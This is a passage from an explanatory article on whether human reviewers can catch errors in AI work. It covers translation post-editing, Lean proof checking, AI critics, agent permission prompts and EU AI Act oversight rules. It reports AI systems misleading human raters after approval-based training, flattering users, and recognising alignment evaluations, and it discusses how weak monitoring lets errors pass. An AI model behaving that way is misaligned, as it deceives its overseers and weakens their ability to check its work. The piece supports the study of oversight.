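Combinations of humans and AI did better at creating things than at making decisions, although only about a tenth of the results involved creation. Post-editing involves both, since the reviewer decides whether a sentence is right and rewrites it if it isn't. The experiments predate today's models, and many tested systems that only classified images or predicted outcomes.

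A later trial, *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), avoided one likely cause of the losses by having clinicians form their own opinion. It gave 70 clinicians difficult diagnostic cases. The clinician and the AI each assessed the case, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and disagreed. Clinicians scored 85 percent when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82 percent when they gave theirs first, compared with 75 percent using ordinary references. The AI alone scored 90 percent, which was not significantly different from either combination. The AI clearly improved the clinicians' scores, but the trial gives no sign that adding a clinician improved on the AI alone.

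### What a reviewer needs

To improve a strong system's work, a reviewer has to be able to recognise an error on seeing it. Checking also has to take less effort than redoing the work, and the errors the reviewer tends to miss have to differ from those the system tends to make.

| | Translation | Mathematical proof | Long task by an AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the reviewer recognise an error? | Usually, with the source text and good knowledge of both languages | A specialist usually can, one step at a time | Often only after working out what the agent saw and did |
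| Is checking cheaper than doing? | Yes, though the saving varies widely | Usually much cheaper | Yes, if a test can settle the result; otherwise perhaps not |
| Does the reviewer miss different errors? | Partly | Yes, if a computer checks a formal proof | Little evidence for people; doubtful for a similar AI model |

Long agent tasks are the hardest of these to review. Suppose an agent spends two days reducing a company's cloud-computing bill, changes 60 settings and reports a saving of 30 percent. A manager can confirm the saving from the next invoice. But the agent may have switched off a backup that nobody will miss until a server fails. To find out, someone has to work out what each of the 60 changes did, which would take ten hours at ten minutes each.

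Liu and colleagues offer the best evidence that people and machines miss different errors. A second professional's corrections to a human translation into German lowered the error penalty from 3.79 to 3.53 points, while a language model's corrections to the same translation lowered it to 2.76. The model removed 28 percent of the major errors, and the professional removed 3 percent. However, human editors improved the best machine drafts, while the language model made them slightly worse.

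Automatic checkers can share a mistake with the systems they check. Kanojia and colleagues first used two scoring models to pick the best machine translation of each of 3,277 documents. In about 145 cases, the chosen text was in the wrong language, such as fluent Russian instead of Kazakh. Favouring translations that resembled other high-scoring ones removed only some of these errors, because several systems had made the same mistake. A simple language-identification program or anyone who reads the intended language could catch them.

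This suggests that a weaker reviewer can still help a stronger system if the reviewer makes different mistakes. A second AI model may translate better than the language identifier but still miss the same errors as the first model.

### Proofs that a computer can check

AI systems now prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, and few people could check such a proof quickly. Mathematicians can avoid relying on a reader by having the system write its proof in a formal language such as Lean. A small program called the kernel then checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. The kernel checks only the proof, so the author's ability and the persuasiveness of the explanation don't affect the result.

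A person still has to confirm that the formal statement expresses the intended theorem. Lean's natural numbers have no negatives, for example, so subtracting 3 from 2 gives 0. A formula that subtracts one natural number from another can therefore mean something different in Lean than in ordinary mathematics. The reviewer also has to check the definitions and make sure the proof doesn't rely on extra assumptions, which Lean can list.

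Checking that the Lean statement matches the intended claim is much less work than reading the proof, since a statement may take half a page and its proof thousands of lines. The task resembles post-editing because the reviewer compares two versions of one claim, in ordinary mathematics and in Lean. A valid proof can prove the wrong statement, just as a fluent translation can contain a sentence that isn't in the source.

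### Research that nobody can check in advance

No program can confirm that a research proposal is a good idea. People find out from the results, perhaps years later, and until then they depend on experts' judgment.

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested whether AI models can supply this judgment by having them choose the better of two AI safety research proposals in 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60 percent of the time, compared with an estimated 77 percent for people. With only 92 pairs, the 95 percent interval for the best model is about 50 to 69 percent, so it may have done no better than chance. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* (November 2026), two newer models scored near chance and one below it.

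The estimate for people matters as much as the models' scores. If experts match the labels only about three-quarters of the time, a human reviewer's approval is also weak evidence that a proposal is good.

AI proposals may also look better than they are. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six language models write research proposals from papers available in 2025, then compared them with papers researchers published in 2026. In a blind review of a selection, experts rated the AI proposals closest to the human work in presentation and furthest behind in expected success.

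Telling an AI reviewer to be stricter only partly helps. *SoundnessBench* (2026) reports that, with a standard prompt, an older open model, LLaMA-3.3-70B, identified 5.4 percent of the proposals that experts considered unsound. With a harsh prompt, it identified 55.6 percent, but the share of sound proposals it accepted fell from 100 to 74.4 percent. It was still poor at telling sound proposals from unsound ones. Its sensitivity with the harsh prompt, using the earlier formula for *d′*, was about 0.8, compared with 2.56 for the airport screener in the earlier example.

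### AI systems that criticise AI output

Another approach is to give the human reviewer a list of possible errors from an AI critic. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI trained a version of GPT-4 as such a critic. It learned from examples in which contractors inserted bugs into code written by ChatGPT and described them. On code that contained ChatGPT's own errors, people preferred the critic's comments to those of paid human reviewers 63 percent of the time. The critic also caught more bugs than the human reviewers.

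However, the critic sometimes described bugs that didn't exist. Teams of contractors and the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The people contributed mainly by rejecting false alarms, which is useful but different from finding errors that the AI has missed.

In Tufano and colleagues' experiment, described earlier, GPT-4's code reviews, by contrast, didn't help developers find more of the planted problems. An AI critic may have to be much better than the human reviewer before it helps.

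OpenAI later put an AI code reviewer into everyday use. *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (2025) reports that programmers changed their code after just over half of the reviewer's comments. The company chose to let the reviewer miss some bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms, because programmers ignore a tool that often wastes their time. This makes each comment more useful, but it makes a review with no comments weaker evidence that the code is correct.

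Reviewers can also hear both sides of an argument. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two AI models argue for different answers to questions about a story. Human judges who couldn't read the story chose the right answer 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without a debate. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program verified the quotations, so the judges had some reliable evidence, but a dispute over whether a research plan will work has no such text to quote from.

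### Training a system on people's approval

Developers train many language models partly by having people compare or rate answers, then making the highly rated kinds of answer more likely. If the raters miss an error, training rewards the model as if the answer were correct.

Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how training a model on human approval affects people's ability to review its work. People had three to ten minutes to judge the model's answers to questions about a long passage, or its solutions to programming problems. After the training, the model's answers convinced more people but were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points for the reading questions and 18.3 points for the programs.

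The time limit was part of the reason, since people with an hour might have caught more of the errors, but real reviewers also have deadlines. The experiment doesn't show that a model has to intend to mislead anyone. Training on approval can select convincing errors the same way it selects good answers.

A milder version of the problem reached the public in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively flattering, and then withdrew it. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explains that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training, which probably weakened other safeguards. Some expert testers had said before the release that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but its test scores and a small user trial looked good.

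Most of the machine translation systems in the earlier studies had learned to imitate existing translations and had not been trained on whether post-editors noticed their errors. The catch rates in those studies may therefore be too high for a model trained on its reviewers' approval. A developer can reduce the problem by rewarding results that a test or proof checker confirms, or by having raters work slowly with expert help.

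### Approving an agent's requests

AI agents that write code or use a computer often ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic reports in *Claude Code auto mode* (2026) that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of these requests.

Users' 93 percent approval rate suggests automation bias but doesn't prove it. If only one request in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. The more important measure is the share of harmful requests that users refuse. If they refused 7 percent of all requests at random, they would stop only about 7 percent of the harmful ones. A company could estimate this share by planting harmless imitations of dangerous requests and counting how many its staff approve.

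Experienced users tend to stop checking each request. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), also by Anthropic, found that new users let Claude Code approve all its own actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while people with about 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. But experienced users interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Instead of approving each action, they may have watched the work and stepped in when something looked wrong, which isn't necessarily less careful.

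People may pay more attention to each permission request when an AI agent makes fewer of them. In *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), Anthropic says that confining its agent to approved files and websites reduced requests by 84 percent in its own use, because the agent asked only to go beyond those limits. Confinement also makes dangerous requests a larger share of those that remain, and people miss less of what they are looking for when it appears often. Nobody seems to have tested whether confinement improves people's decisions about agents' requests.

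Some of these decisions are final, as when an agent sends an email, makes a payment or deletes the only copy of a file. A post-editor can correct a draft at any time before publication, and a publisher can often correct it afterwards. Anthropic's study of autonomy classified only 0.8 percent of agents' actions as irreversible, which would still be 80 in every 10,000. Reading the agent's report at the end of the day would be too late to stop these actions, so a company can have the agent prepare them for a person to carry out, or delay them long enough for someone to object.

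### Systems that recognise a test

A translation program translates a leaflet the same way whether or not someone is evaluating it, but newer AI systems may recognise an evaluation. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases. An alignment evaluation tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

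Although the model considered that it might be in a test, this may not have changed its behaviour. But good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence about ordinary work if the model can tell the two apart. A company that wants to know how many errors an agent makes should therefore examine a random sample of its real work as well as its test results.

Planted errors are still useful here because they test the reviewer. If someone inserts an error into an agent's finished work, the agent's suspicions don't affect whether the reviewer finds it.

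### Whether human review can keep up

The optimistic case is that people can check a system's work without matching its ability. A proof checker reduces thousands of lines of reasoning to a statement that a mathematician can read, and an AI critic can point to the one line in a program that needs attention. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, people gave mostly correct answers about a story they hadn't read. AI critics improve as models do, so reviewers' tools may improve as quickly as the work under review.

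In the pessimistic case, people will keep approving work without affecting it. An agent can produce more than anyone has time to read, and most of it will be correct. The reviewer's skill may weaken or never develop. If an AI critic finds nearly all the errors that people can find, the human check mainly adds delay. A company may still keep the check because a signature shows customers and courts that someone was responsible.

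Adding a human reviewer after an AI critic can improve the results in some work and worsen them in other work, depending on what the person contributes. Suppose an agent makes 100 serious errors a year. The critic catches 80, and a person working alone would catch 50. If the person searches independently and is as likely to find the critic's misses as any other error, they find 10 of the remaining 20, for a total of 90. If they read only the critic's comments, they find none of those 20. If they also mistakenly dismiss one in twenty of the critic's correct warnings, the total falls to 76, which is worse than using the critic alone.

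A company can test whether its human review adds anything by planting errors and comparing the AI critic's results before and after a person checks them. If there is no difference over a large enough sample, the human check is a formality. The company could then assign reviewers to work where people still find errors that the critic misses, or where no checker exists. The results of *TASTE* suggest that AI critics are not yet good enough to choose research proposals for people.

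### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams or assesses people's creditworthiness. An ordinary translation program or coding assistant would not usually be in this class.

The provider, meaning the company that develops the system or has it developed, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The measures have to suit the risks, the system's autonomy and the setting. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the system must enable the people overseeing it to:

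- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or a similar procedure

Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two such people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the Act allows exceptions in areas such as policing and border control.

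Article 14 sets no minimum catch rate, and a company could meet several of its requirements on paper while its reviewers missed most errors. Making reviewers aware of automation bias may not be enough, since warnings made no difference in the experiments on writing with a biased assistant. But the provider has to make *effective* oversight possible. A company that measures how many planted errors its overseers catch would have much better evidence that its oversight is effective than one that only records their approvals.

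These duties were due to begin in August 2026 for most high-risk systems. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery.
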